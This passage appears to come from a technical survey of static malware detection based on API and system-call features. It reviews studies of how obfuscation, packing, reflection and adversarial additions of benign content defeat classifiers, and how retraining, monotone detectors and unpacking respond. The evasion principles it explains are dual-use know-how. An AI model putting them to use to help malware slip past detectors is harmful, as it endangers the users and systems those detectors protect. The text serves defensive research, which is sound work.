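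A detector that reads only the import table avoids this problem, because disguising a call instruction does not remove the function's name from the table. But a program can leave a function out of the table and look up its address at run time, as packers do when they rebuild an import table. The extractor then finds the lookup function but not the functions the program looked up, unless it can trace the text passed to the lookup. The Windows worm Evol found its system functions this way and also disguised its call instructions.

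A name can also be missing because a Linux program makes a system call by number, through the general `syscall()` wrapper. *Using Syscall() for Obfuscation/Fileless Activity* (Mertens, 2025), published by the SANS Internet Storm Center on 20 October 2025, describes a Python script for Linux that used a numbered call to create a file in memory rather than on disk. The script contained an encoded second program that encrypted files by a very simple method. Only 4 of 62 scanners on VirusTotal flagged the script. Mertens thought it looked more like a proof of concept than finished malware.

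The number was visible in the script, so an extractor with a table of Linux system calls could have identified the call as `memfd_create`. The missing name may have contributed little to the low detection rate, since the script also hid its payload by encoding it. Mertens did not test a version that made the call by name. The extraction tools described earlier could not have read the script, because they work on compiled programs.

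Virtualised code is written in a private language and run by an interpreter inside the program. Disassembly may succeed, but it yields the interpreter's code, and the original calls are in data that the disassembler cannot interpret. If the interpreter makes every system call from the same place, the extractor faces a harder version of the general-wrapper problem, because the call number comes from that data. No published experiment appears to have measured the effect of virtualisation on call features.

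### Constants that are hard to compute

The tools that work out system-call numbers depend on finding a constant, which SysFilter could nearly always do in Debian software. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007), Moser, Kruegel and Kirda examined what happens when an attacker hides the constants. They replaced them with "opaque constants", code that always produces the same value when run but makes that value difficult for a static tool to determine.

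Programs use constants for call and jump targets, variable locations and the positions of import-table entries, so hiding these constants disrupts several extraction steps. An opaque constant could also hide a system-call number from a tool that tracks values through the code, although Moser and colleagues tested their method on calls to Windows libraries.

The researchers wanted to know whether the obfuscation would defeat a new kind of detector that searched for behaviour instead of fixed byte patterns. One such detector looked for code that stores the program's own file name in a variable and then passes that variable to a function that copies files, as a worm does when it copies itself. The detector recognised three Windows worms (two variants of MyDoom and one of Klez), but none of them after the researchers had obfuscated them.

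When the researchers disguised the calls and jumps, the disassembler IDA made so many errors that the detector could not find the library calls. Without the disguise, IDA decoded the worms correctly, but the detector could not determine which import-table entry each call used. Even with that information, it could not have confirmed that the two calls shared a variable.

Four commercial scanners had also recognised the original worms. After obfuscation, Kaspersky and Ikarus missed all three, while McAfee and AntiVir missed one each. The latter two relied at least partly on simple patterns of bytes in the worms' data. The obfuscation had not changed those bytes, so the patterns could still match even though a much more sophisticated analysis failed.

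The method was practical for an attacker. The researchers rewrote 93 standard Linux utilities, which then passed all 210 of their tests. They also rewrote 774 other Linux programs, and only 11 crashed. The simpler form of the obfuscation more than tripled the average code size and made processor-intensive programs take about 50% longer to run. Malware authors may not mind the slowdown, since their programs run on other people's computers.

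### What the argument proves

Moser and colleagues concluded that static analysis alone might no longer be enough to identify malware. They also made the stronger claim that some of their opaque constants are provably hard for any static analyser. The value of such a constant depends on whether a logical formula has a solution, a problem known as 3SAT. No known method solves every case of 3SAT efficiently, so an analyser that had to determine every such constant exactly would sometimes take impractically long.

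*On Manufacturing Resilient Opaque Constructs Against Static Analysis* (Sheridan and Sherr) points out that 3SAT is known to be hard only in its worst cases, so randomly generated formulas may be easy. To close this gap, it describes how to generate formulas for which a standard form of proof always takes exponentially long, but it argues that even this guarantee has little practical value because a malware detector does not need proof.

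Formulas of the kind they describe almost never have a solution. A tool that recognises such a formula can therefore assume it has no solution, fill in the constant and continue. Sheridan and Sherr calculate that the probability of the tool discarding a branch the program might take is below 0.0006%. This shortcut works on only one family of formulas, and an attacker could use another. Sheridan and Sherr suspect, but have not proved, that similar shortcuts exist for every such scheme, because a generator that must know the answers in advance can produce only a limited range of problems.

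Moser and colleagues showed that a skilled attacker could defeat one kind of static detector, but their experiment provides no evidence about how often attackers do so. They chose the three worms because the detector already had a description of their behaviour, and they wrote that nobody had yet encountered such techniques in real malware. Carrillo-Mondéjar and colleagues noted a lack of obfuscation in unpacked Linux malware, which suggests that elaborate methods were still uncommon in 2016 and 2017.

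The result also depends on the features. Hiding which import-table entry a call uses leaves the function's name in the table, so it would have had little effect on a classifier that used only the set of imported names. A classifier that used Linux system calls from a statically linked, stripped program would be more affected, because its extractor has no names to use and must recover the system-call numbers.

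Moser and colleagues note that their obfuscated programs contained many return instructions but no ordinary calls, which a detector could treat as a warning sign. But legitimate companies also obfuscate software, so this would cause false alarms. The researchers favoured running the program instead, because most of their changes do not affect what a dynamic tool records.

### Why Android apps keep some names

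Most Android apps consist mainly of bytecode, instructions for a software layer on the phone rather than for its processor. The bytecode refers to methods (functions that belong to a class) by name. If the backup program from the first section were an Android app, it might define a method called `sendBackup` that calls platform methods to open a file and use the network.

Renaming could change `sendBackup` to a meaningless name throughout the app without affecting how the app works. It cannot change the names of platform methods, because those methods are part of the phone's software and can be called only by their published names. Renaming should therefore not affect a feature that records calls to platform methods.

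Reflection, a Java feature that lets a program select a method by supplying its name as text, can hide such a call. The extractor finds a call to the reflection function, while the name of the intended method appears only as a string elsewhere in the code. A tool can often trace the string and recover the name, but not if the app has encrypted it. Encrypting strings alone leaves direct calls in place, but encrypting the code removes them, as packing does.

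Call indirection puts an extra method between a caller and the method it calls. The platform call remains in the app, but the extra method now makes it. This has little effect on a detector that uses the set of calls, but much more on one that uses their order or the shape of the call graph.

### Call order and call graphs

*MAMADROID* (Mariconti, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2016) presents a detector that uses the order of calls. MaMaDroid extracts an app's call graph without running the app, lists the possible paths through the graph, and replaces each call with either its package (340 categories) or its family, such as "java" or "android" (11 categories). Two of the categories are for code that does not come from the platform. "Self-defined" covers methods the developer wrote, and "obfuscated" covers methods whose names no longer reveal what they belong to.

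For each pair of categories j and k, MaMaDroid then calculates the probability that a call in category j leads to one in category k:

P_jk = O_jk / Σᵢ O_ji

Here O_jk is the number of times k follows j, and the sum covers every category i that can follow j. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current one. With 11 families, each app has 11 × 11 = 121 probabilities, which the classifier uses as features.

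Mariconti and colleagues used the categories mainly to keep the detector working as Android's functions changed. They tested it on 8,447 benign and 35,493 malicious apps from 2010 to 2016. Its F1 score was as high as 99% on apps from the same period as the training data. The score averaged 87% on apps one year newer and 73% on apps two years newer, compared with 46% and 42% for an earlier detector that used the frequency of individual calls.

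The researchers also argued that adding useless calls would not change the probabilities significantly. This may depend on where the calls are added. Suppose the developer's own methods call "android" methods three times and a "java" method once, so the probability of moving from "self-defined" to "android" is 3/4. If call indirection routes each of the four calls through an extra method, it adds four moves from "self-defined" to "self-defined". The probability of moving from "self-defined" to "android" then falls to 3/8, although the app makes the same platform calls as before.

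Ikram, Beaume and Kaafar (2019), in *DaDiDroid*, found that MaMaDroid was vulnerable to such changes. Their detector, DaDiDroid, also reduces calls to families but describes the resulting graph with 23 overall measures, such as density and average path length. They trained both detectors on apps without obfuscation, then tested them on malware with call indirection or string encryption and on 1,788 newer benign apps that they had not altered.

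| Technique | Malicious apps tested | Detected by DaDiDroid | Detected by MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call indirection | 210 | 92.9% | 70.0% |
| String encoding and encryption | 673 | 79.5% | 13.7% |

In both tests, DaDiDroid wrongly flagged about 4.5% of the benign apps and MaMaDroid about 3.5%. The summary row in the published results gives detection rates of 82.7% for DaDiDroid and 27.1% for MaMaDroid across four techniques, including packing and renaming, but the row's other figures match the 883 apps from these two tests alone.

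Ikram and colleagues do not report how the detectors scored on the same malware before obfuscation, so the results show that DaDiDroid did better on these apps but not how much obfuscation lowered either detector's score. The very low figure for string encryption is surprising, since encrypting a string does not remove a direct platform call. The figure may be low because the app has to call a decryption routine wherever it uses a string, which would add many new transitions.

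To test the effect of renaming, the researchers trained the detectors on apps with ordinary names and tested them on a growing share of apps whose developers had shortened the names. DaDiDroid's F1 fell from 88% to 83% and MaMaDroid's from 87% to 78%. Renaming could affect MaMaDroid without changing any platform call if it moved the developer's methods from the "self-defined" category to "obfuscated". But the apps with shortened names were different apps rather than renamed copies, so other differences may explain part of the fall.

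A third detector, *Obfusifier*, by Li, Sun and colleagues, keeps only platform methods in the graph, because obfuscation can add or rename an app's own methods but has to leave platform methods intact. It connects platform methods directly wherever a path through the removed methods linked them. In one app the researchers examined, obfuscation had increased the number of methods from 4,948 to 6,387 and the number of calls from 7,244 to 8,683. Both rose by 1,439, as one would expect if each extra method added one call, and removing the extra methods undoes this change.

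Li and colleagues trained classifiers on 4,300 benign and 4,300 malicious unobfuscated apps and measured accuracy on these apps by cross-validation. They then tested the classifiers on 568 other benign apps and 568 malicious ones to which they had applied renaming, call indirection, junk code, reordering and string encryption together. The table shows F1 scores before and after obfuscation.

| Features | Random forest | Decision tree |
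|---|---|---|
| Graph of platform methods only | 93.1% → 94.6% | 91.1% → 93.1% |
| Full call graph | 94.1% → 77.9% | 92.5% → 90.8% |
| All features, including paths and file sizes | 95.5% → 89.9% | 94.1% → 93.4% |

The platform-only graph remained effective against obfuscation with both classifiers. With the full graph, the random forest detected only 68.4% of the obfuscated malware, but the decision tree's performance fell by less than two percentage points. The harm from obfuscation thus depended on the learning method as well as the features. Without the full-graph features, the combined system reached an F1 of about 95% on the obfuscated test.

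The before and after scores come from different apps, so small differences between them may mean little. The transformations did not include reflection, which is the most direct way to remove a platform call from the graph. Li and colleagues say that their approach cannot handle encrypted bytecode. Its success therefore supports features that use only platform calls when those calls are still visible.

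### Call counts

Counts ignore a call's position in the graph, so call indirection should affect them less. *Lightweight, Obfuscation-Resilient Detection and Family Identification of Android Malware* (Garcia, Hammad and Malek, 2016) tested a detector called RevealDroid that counts an app's calls to each platform method and package. It also counts calls made by reflection, separating those whose class and method it can both recover from those where it can recover only the method or neither. A call whose name is hidden therefore still contributes to the classification. DroidSieve, another Android detector, also uses features that obfuscation changes.

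Garcia and colleagues compared RevealDroid with three other detectors. They altered 1,188 malicious apps, using as many of four transformations as possible: call indirection, class renaming, array encryption and string encryption. Each pair of figures below gives the result without the altered apps, then with them.

| Detector and its main features | Malware detected | Benign apps wrongly flagged | Average F1 |
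|---|---|---|---|
| RevealDroid (call counts, reflection, native calls) | 98% → 95% | 12% → 28% | 96% → 85% |
| Adagio (function-call graphs) | 98% → 54% | 24% → 27% | 90% → 62% |
| Drebin's distinctive features (network addresses, permissions) | 99% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 99% → 25% |
| MUDFLOW (flows of data between sensitive functions) | 99% → 99% | 66% → 53% | 71% → 74% |

RevealDroid's average F1 fell by 11 points, but obfuscation probably caused only a small part of this. Its detection rate fell by three points, and most of the drop in F1 came from false alarms on unaltered benign apps. The second test used a different training set, with about twice as many malicious apps and almost the same number of benign ones, which may have made the classifier more likely to label an app malicious.

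Adagio's loss is better evidence that obfuscation does harm, because it missed nearly half of the altered malware while its false alarms barely changed. The researchers attribute this to call indirection, which changes the graph that Adagio uses. Drebin's collapse provides little evidence about call features, because Garcia and colleagues could not obtain the original detector, which also used platform calls, and tested only three types of feature. Most of those features were network addresses, which string encryption hides.

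Ikram and colleagues took the malware for their call-indirection and string-encryption tests from an earlier collection by the same team. If that team also combined transformations in that collection, the labels in the DaDiDroid results may not separate the effects of each technique.

Garcia and colleagues also tested RevealDroid on 1,109 malicious apps that they had altered to use reflection, and it detected all of them. However, they trained the detector on their entire collection, which may have included the original versions of those apps. They did not report a matching test on benign apps, and without one, the result can't be distinguished from that of a detector that treats heavy use of reflection as a sign of malware.

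### The same apps with several obfuscators

Most of these experiments used one obfuscation tool and altered only the malware. *Light up that Droid!* (Molina-Coronado, Ruggia and colleagues, 2025) used three open-source tools and altered benign apps as well. The study applied five types of change to 4,749 benign and 4,067 malicious apps that showed no sign of obfuscation, producing more than 95,000 altered apps. Some combinations of tool and change did not work. With both the original and altered apps, the researchers could measure how much the features changed and whether a classifier changed its verdict.

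One group of features recorded whether an app calls each of 66,118 API methods. To compare two versions of an app, the researchers divided the number of methods found in both by the number found in either. They used the same kind of overlap measure for the verdicts of a random forest trained on unaltered apps. Each cell in the table shows the overlap of the API features, followed by the overlap of the verdicts. A value of 1 means no change.

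| Change | ObfuscAPK | DroidChameleon | AAMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 0.480 / 0.986 | did not work | 0.717 / 0.992 |
| Junk code and reordering | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Call indirection | 0.493 / 1.0 | 0.718 / 1.0 | 0.489 / 1.0 |
| Reflection | 0.985 / 0.946 | 0.407 / 0.305 | 0.487 / 0.998 |
| Encryption | 0.994 / 1.0 | 0.999 / 1.0 | did not work |

Renaming changed many of the features because apps often include their own copies of library code, and the tools renamed methods in those copies too. This does not contradict the argument that platform names have to stay the same, since the copies are part of the app. Renaming methods in them can still break an app. The classifier's verdicts hardly changed, presumably because it relied on calls to the phone's own functions. Call indirection also changed the features, by adding new methods to the copied classes, but it did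 not change any verdicts.

The effect of reflection varied greatly with the tool. Molina-Coronado and colleagues explain that DroidChameleon converts every call whose package is on a fixed list, while the other two tools choose calls more carefully. This explanation fits the small change ObfuscAPK made, but AAMO altered almost as many features as DroidChameleon and changed almost no verdicts. Which calls disappear seems to matter more than how many. A study using a single tool could therefore have concluded that reflection is harmless if the tool was AAMO, or devastating if it was DroidChameleon.

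The same experiment supports the explanation that Damodaran and colleagues suggested for their Windows results but did not test. Junk code and reordering left only 11% to 27% overlap in features that counted pairs of bytecode instructions, and 9% to 45% overlap in the verdicts based on them. The API features and the verdicts based on them did not change.

Molina-Coronado and colleagues then trained complete detectors on unaltered apps and tested them on both versions. This time the altered test sets included benign apps.

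| Detector | Malware detected | Benign apps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| API calls only | 92.8% → 85.8% | 8.1% → 6.0% |
| API calls, permissions and strings | 92.0% → 88.9% | 6.5% → 4.4% |
| Drebin | 91.4% → 87.6% | 10.3% → 8.8% |
| RevealDroid | 85.6% → 83.2% | 11.7% → 12.0% |

The detection rate of the detector that used only API calls fell by seven percentage points, which the researchers attribute mainly to reflection. About a fifth of the altered malicious apps used reflection, so if it caused the entire fall and the researchers pooled all the apps, the detection rate for that group would have fallen by about 34 points. Adding permissions and strings recovered some of the loss, because reflection seldom removes them.

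RevealDroid lost little accuracy, but its detection rate was already the lowest before obfuscation, far below the 98% in its designers' test. Drebin still detected 87.6% of the altered malware, compared with none in the test by Garcia and colleagues. In this test, it had a fuller set of features, including API calls, and each app had undergone only one type of change. The researchers did not test combinations, so a reflective call with an encrypted name, for example, may reduce detection more than the results in the table. They also left packing for future work.

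### From platform functions to kernel calls

An app cannot rename a platform method, and a Linux program cannot change a system call's number, because the platform and the kernel accept only the existing identifiers. But the program needs the right identifier only when it makes the call. Until then, it can keep a method's name encrypted or calculate a system-call number in a way that a static tool cannot follow.

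The identifier is usually easier to find in Android bytecode than in a compiled Linux program. The bytecode file labels its classes and methods, and a direct call includes its target's name. On Linux, an extractor may have to separate code from data, rebuild the control-flow graph and track the system-call number through registers and memory, without the help of names. The Android experiments did not test these steps, so a feature that survived call indirection in bytecode could still be lost in a compiled program if the disassembler never found the code that makes the call.

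In other respects, system calls may be more stable than API features. Much of the code that the Android tools added consisted of extra methods and decryption routines, which change API features. But a method that only forwards a call, or a routine that decrypts text already in memory, need not make any system calls. A perfect extractor could therefore list the same system calls before and after such a change, although their positions in the graph might differ.

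RevealDroid comes closest to testing this because it examines the native code in some Android apps, which is compiled for the phone's processor like an ordinary Linux program. Garcia and colleagues collected the names of external functions that this code calls, including system-call wrappers such as `chmod`. Of the 1,054 features that their selection procedure kept, 454 were native calls. The researchers expected these calls to be difficult to obfuscate but acknowledged that a program could encrypt the names and look up the functions at run time, which they said nobody had yet observed in Android malware. None of the four transformations in their main test altered native code, so the high detection rate doesn't show how well those features would work if an attacker obfuscated that code.

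## How attackers adapt to static detectors

The obfuscation described so far makes a program harder for any tool to read. An attacker may instead target one detector, altering a malicious file until that detector classifies it as benign. A static extractor may still be able to read the altered file, called an adversarial sample, perfectly.

### Altered features and altered files

A classifier receives a feature vector, the list of numbers that an extractor produces from a file. Suppose a detector flagged the backup program from the first section because it sends data over the network and deletes the original. Changing the vector's entry for `unlink` from 1 to 0 is easy, but to get the same result by editing the file, the attacker would have to hide the call or remove it, and removing it would stop the program from deleting anything.

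The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) calls a change to the feature vector a feature-space attack and a change to the program a problem-space attack. Problem-space attacks are harder because there is usually no way to derive a program from a given vector. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) adds that the program has to keep working, and that a valid change to a file can alter features the attacker did not mean to change. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) introduced the term "side-effect features" for these. For instance, adding a library function to a statically linked program may also add several system calls.

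Many proposed attacks produce only a feature vector, as Park (2020) points out in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*. These attacks reveal a weakness in the classifier but do not show that a working program could exploit it. The distinction also matters for defence. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tried to make a malware classifier more robust by training it on altered vectors, but this did not help against altered files, even with four times the budget. The real alterations moved the features in different directions from the artificial ones, so the training had covered the wrong cases.

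### Why adding is easier than removing

To fool an image classifier, an attacker usually has to make changes too small for people to notice. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that this limit does not apply to malware. Victims do not inspect a program's bytes, so an attacker can add a lot of content to a program as long as it still works.

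Existing tools can add material to Windows programs automatically. Gimenez and colleagues mention useless system calls as one example of what an attacker could add. Removing an import generally requires the source code, which a criminal who rents malware from its developer may not have, and removing a call that the program needs would break the program.

An attacker can sometimes replace a call with an equivalent one. For example, replacing CreateFile with another function that opens files lowers one count and raises another, but does not change a feature that counts both functions together.

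The effect of adding calls depends on how the detector represents them. The table shows what happens if someone adds 15 calls ranked Low to the backup program, using the invented risk ranks from the third section.

| Feature | Original program | After the additions |
|---|---|---|
| Set of calls | five calls | the same five, plus any new ones |
| Number of calls ranked High | 2 | 2 |
| Share of calls ranked High | 40% | 10% |
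| Total rank score | 10 | 25 |
| Diversity score | 1.52 | 0.75 |

The share of high-risk calls falls by three-quarters, although the program still does everything it did before. For this reason, Gimenez and colleagues consider histograms and other proportions fragile and recommend avoiding them. MaMaDroid's transition probabilities are also proportions. Adding calls cannot lower a count, but it can still help an attacker if the classifier associates a higher count with benign software.

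Sets have a similar weakness. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, explain it for linear classifiers, which calculate a file's score as follows:

score = b + Σ wₛ

Here b is a constant, and the sum covers every feature s that the file contains. Features typical of malware have positive weights, and features typical of benign software have negative ones. If a file scores 3 and each added feature has a weight of −0.5, seven additions bring the score below zero, even though the file still has all its malicious features. The first layer of an ordinary neural network computes similar sums, so benign features can cancel malicious ones there too.

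### Attacks on Windows detectors

In the experiment mentioned in the first section, Aghakhani and colleagues attacked a classifier with a false positive rate of 9.70% and a false negative rate of 5.33%. The classifier detected 2,494 malicious files, and the researchers altered 2,483 of them so that it classified them as benign. For 1,966 of these, its confidence in the benign label was above 0.9.

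The experiment shows that including imports in a classifier's features does not protect it if it also relies on features that are easier to change. The experiment does not measure how easily an attacker could manipulate call features, because the alterations did not target calls.

Bettaieb and colleagues attacked the two static detectors from their packing experiment, one tabular and one graph model. They altered only malware that the detectors had detected before the changes. The main test set came from the same sources as the training data. A second set combined recent malware from MalwareBazaar with benign programs from a collection of free software.

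| Measure | Tabular model | Graph model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked files that evaded detection, main test set | 99.1% | 0% |
| Attacked files that evaded detection, other sources | 98.4% | 1.4% |
| Accuracy on unaltered files, main test set, before and after retraining | 99.7% → 99.6% | 98.7% → 99.0% |
| Accuracy on unaltered files, other sources, before and after retraining | 76.4% → 53.2% | 76.2% → 79.5% |
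| Evading files detected after retraining, main test set | 99.9% | none to test |
| Evading files detected after retraining, other sources | 10.6% | 83.3% |

The attack looked for changes that would fool the tabular model, and most of those changes did not affect the graphs, so the first two rows do not show that graphs are robust. Only six files evaded the graph model, all from the other sources. Bettaieb and colleagues say that the robustness of graph-based models remains uncertain and that attacks designed for them would be more informative. *PhantomCall* (2026) has since presented an attack aimed at function-call graphs. Its targets include MalGraph, the model design that Bettaieb and colleagues used.

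In a direct test of call features, Brahimi and colleagues added benign imports to malicious files and ran their import-based Windows detector on them. It caught 95.00% of these files, compared with 94.68% of the malware in the ordinary test set, so the detection rate did not drop. They report a drop of 0.35 percentage points because they compare the 95.00% with the detector's overall accuracy of 95.35%.

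The comparison with the ordinary test set may still miss a small effect, because the altered files could have been easier to detect before they were changed. In two other tests, the researchers padded parts of malicious files that the detector does not read, and the detector caught 97.85% and 97.01% of them. If the files in all three tests were similar, the added imports lowered detection by two or three points, which is only two or three files in a test of about 100.

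Brahimi and colleagues do not say they tailored the imports to their detector. Their test therefore suggests that the detector tolerates some unrelated additions, but does not show how it would withstand an attacker who searched for the most effective ones.

### Retraining on attacked files

An obvious response is adversarial retraining, which adds attacked files, labelled as malware, to the training data. Bettaieb and colleagues altered the malware in their training set, added the altered files to the set and retrained both models from scratch.

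On the main test set, the retrained tabular model caught nearly all the files that had evaded it, but on files from other sources it caught only 10.6%. Its accuracy on unaltered files from those sources also fell to 53.2%, barely better than guessing, since half of the files were malicious.

The researchers suggest that preparing a model for one kind of change can make it less effective against others. The new training set also had about twice as many malicious files as benign ones, but this is probably not the main reason the model missed about nine in ten of the attacked files, because such an imbalance would normally make a model raise more false alarms.

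The retrained graph model caught five of the six files that had evaded it, but six files are too few to support a conclusion. Its accuracy on unaltered files from other sources rose slightly, so retraining does not inevitably harm a model as it harmed the tabular one.

Gimenez and colleagues had better results. With 1,033 adversarial samples in the training data, their classifiers resisted about 95% of attacks and separated malicious from benign files as well as before. The test malware came from different families than the training malware, but all of it came from one collection, and the researchers used the same attack tools for training and testing. Both studies are consistent with retraining helping against a familiar attack on familiar kinds of files. Bettaieb and colleagues' results show that it can fail badly when the files come from elsewhere.

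Herzog and colleagues studied continual retraining using 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024 and features such as permissions, API calls and network addresses. They trained each detector on the apps from 2021, then updated it each month with 400 newly labelled ones. In one experiment, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector altered all the malware from January 2022 onwards, so the monthly updates included altered apps.

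Retraining on these apps substantially reduced evasion for some detectors. The share of detected malware that the attacker could get classified as benign fell from 100% to 26% for DRMD, a recent neural network, but stayed at 100% for Drebin, a linear classifier from 2014.

Evasion rates can be misleading because they cover only malware that a detector would have caught without the attack. A detector that already misses more malware has fewer detections for an attack to reverse. F1 avoids this problem, and DRMD's F1 fell from 43.6% to 32.3% under attack.

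### Detectors whose scores cannot fall

Another defence is to design the classifier so that additions cannot lower its malware score. Such a classifier is called monotone. If S is the set of features in a file and A is any set of added features, its score f satisfies

f(S ∪ A) ≥ f(S).

Herzog and colleagues built a monotone detector called MalSets. It converts each feature in a file into a list of 200 numbers and keeps the largest value in each position across all features. An added feature can raise a maximum but cannot lower one. MalSets then multiplies each maximum by a non-negative weight and adds up the results, so adding features cannot reduce the file's score.

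The table compares MalSets with several other detectors and with the same kind of model without the restriction on its final weights. The last two columns come from the experiment in which attacked apps entered the monthly updates.

| Detector | F1 without an attack | Evasion before learning from attacked apps | Evasion after | F1 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 30.5% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
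| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 37.5% | 100% | 55.4% | 17.4% |
| DRMD | 43.6% | 100% | 26.0% | 32.3% |
| MalSets design, unrestricted | 48.1% | 96.5% | 24.5% | 36.7% |
| MonoGBT (monotone decision trees) | 23.9% | 0% | 0% | 23.9% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% | 0% | 38.4% |

The F1 scores are much lower than those in most earlier experiments. Only about one app in ten was malicious, and the test apps were up to three years newer than the original training data.

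Without an attack, restricting the detector to be monotone lowered F1 from 48.1% to 38.4%, because a monotone detector cannot use any feature as evidence that an app is benign. Under attack, MalSets did slightly better than the unrestricted version, even though the unrestricted version was trained on attacked apps. The restriction is therefore worthwhile only if such attacks are common enough.

The evasion figures of zero result from the design of the experiments, which allowed the attacker only to add features. The other evasion figures depend on a simulation in which the researchers applied the recorded effects of adding pieces of benign code, up to 100 per app. They did not rebuild every app, so they did not confirm that each altered app would run.

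An attacker who saw only the detector's verdicts and added benign code at random still got an average of 62.3% of detected malware classified as benign across the non-monotone detectors, compared with 96.4% for an attacker with full knowledge. Random additions did far more harm here than in the test by Brahimi and colleagues, but the two tests used different detectors, features and amounts of added material.

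Attackers can still evade a monotone classifier if adding content to a file lowers some of its features. Gimenez and colleagues ran eight automated attacks against several classifiers, using 200 malicious Windows files that each classifier had detected. With the standard EMBER features, which include proportions, monotone decision trees resisted every attack on 73.5% of the files, compared with 75.0% for ordinary trees. With 40 features chosen because they are hard to reduce, such as the number of imported functions, the monotone trees resisted every attack on all the files. But their AUC was only 0.762, compared with 0.923 for ordinary trees with the same features. An ordinary random forest was a better compromise, with an AUC of 0.946, and resisted every attack on 98.5% of the files.

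A detector could be monotone if it used the set of system calls in a file, but not if it used the share of high-risk calls. The guarantee from monotonicity would apply only while the extractor kept finding the original calls. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation from their tests and describe removing malicious features without breaking the program as an open problem. But an attacker may not need to remove a call from the program, because packing and reflection can keep it out of the extracted features while the program still makes it.

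### No known attack on static system-call features

No published attack appears to target system calls extracted statically from program files. The closest is *Learning to Look Benign* (2026), which attacks classifiers that use the import tables of Windows programs and leaves system-call sequences to future work. On Linux, Hrdonka and Jureček (2026) report in *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* that there has been little research of this kind. The classifier they attack uses raw bytes.

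The lack of attacks is weak evidence of robustness, because researchers have built few detectors of this type to attack. Ramamoorthy and colleagues' classifiers used the share of high-risk calls and the diversity score, and an attacker can change both by adding calls. The classifiers also used counts and total scores, which tended to be higher for malware in their data, so adding calls might make a file look more suspicious on those measures. We can't tell which effect would be stronger without an experiment.

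### Evidence from real malware

The attacks described above took place in laboratories, where researchers often knew the detector's features or could query it without limit. In 2019, researchers also defeated a commercial product, finding a way to make Cylance's machine-learning antivirus classify known malware, including WannaCry, as benign. According to Aghakhani and colleagues, the product had difficulty distinguishing malware from computer games, which use some of the same techniques to prevent cheating. Making it stricter would have caused false alarms on games. The demonstration does not show that criminals used the method.

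There is some evidence that real malware adapts to static detectors. Aghakhani and colleagues cite the Zeus family, which kept the entropy of its files low and so escaped rules that treat high entropy as a sign of packing. This targets a common type of check, so it is more specific than general obfuscation, but it does not require knowledge of a particular classifier.

EMBER2024 provides more recent evidence that some malware evades static detectors, but it doesn't show how. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files from 2023 and 2024 that none of the roughly 70 products on VirusTotal detected at first. When the files were scanned again a month or more later, at least five unrelated products detected each one.

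The researchers' own classifiers also did worse on these files. The Linux classifier, which did not use system calls, had an AUC of 0.9933 on the ordinary test set and 0.9311 on the 386 Linux files that had escaped detection. The chance that it rated a random benign file as more suspicious than a random malicious one therefore rose from about 0.7% to 7%.

The 6,315 undetected files may have escaped because they were new, because their authors had packed them, or because someone had altered them to evade detection. Novelty alone probably does not explain it. When Joyce and colleagues tested a classifier on 2,709 files from families missing from its training data, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.8992. It was only 0.5722 for the undetected files, with the same benign files for comparison. Comparing the undetected files with earlier versions of the same malware might show what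 their authors changed and whether any of the changes involved system calls.

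## How defenders recover hidden calls or work without them

A packed program has to restore its original code before running it, and an obfuscated program still has to make the calls it needs. Defenders can therefore unpack the file and extract calls from the restored code, or run the program and record what it does. They can also classify the file by features other than calls. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on Windows and Android API calls, and seldom on system calls.

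### Static unpacking

A defender who knows which packer produced a file can sometimes unpack it easily, as with UPX. This fails when a malware author has modified the packer or written a new one. *Automatic Static Unpacking of Malware Binaries*, by Coogan, Debray and colleagues, proposes a method that does not require knowing the packer. Every unpacking routine writes code to memory that the program later executes, and the method relies on this behavior.

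Their tool disassembles the file and estimates which addresses each instruction may write to. It then looks for pairs of addresses (ℓ, ℓ′) where control can pass from ℓ to ℓ′, the program never modifies ℓ, and it may already have modified ℓ′. Each pair is a possible transition from the unpacking routine to the restored program. The tool works backwards from each transition and collects only the instructions that could have affected the modified memory. For the email worm Hybris-C, the result is a short loop that decrypts 5,418 words of memory, followed by a jump to the first of them.

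The tool runs this extracted routine on a copy of the program's memory and stops when execution reaches a changed instruction. The method is therefore not purely static, but the restored malware never runs. The tool can also remove some checks that would prevent unpacking, such as a test for a particular date. It cannot do so if the program needs an outside value, such as a password, to decrypt itself.

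Coogan and colleagues tested the tool on four malicious programs and a text editor packed with tElock. They compared each program's memory after static unpacking with its memory after unpacking in a debugger, and between 96.33% and 100% of the bytes matched. These percentages include bytes that unpacking never changes. In the worst case, the worm Mydoom, 2,708 bytes were wrong, which is 3.7% of the memory image and 4.7% of the bytes that unpacking changed.

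The wrong bytes were all in the table of addresses for imported functions. Mydoom was packed with UPX, which restores the code first and then the imports, and the tool did not reproduce the second step. An import-based detector would lose the information it needs most, even though the code was correct. One that looks for system-call instructions in the restored code would not need the table. The prototype also handles only one layer of packing, whereas most of the custom packers that Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues examined used several unpacking routines.

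### Putting names back on the calls

Many other unpackers run the packed program and copy its memory once the original code appears, but it is difficult to know when to make the copy. *Eureka* (Sharif, Yegneswaran and colleagues, 2008) presents a tool that copies the memory when the program makes the system call to exit or to start another process.

Some malware does neither at a convenient moment, so Eureka can also count pairs of bytes that are common in x86 code. It calculates

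z = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ₁,

where μ₀ is the earlier average count, μ₁ is the average of recent counts and σ₁ is their standard deviation. If z is above 1.645, the amount of code in memory has probably increased, and Eureka makes a copy.

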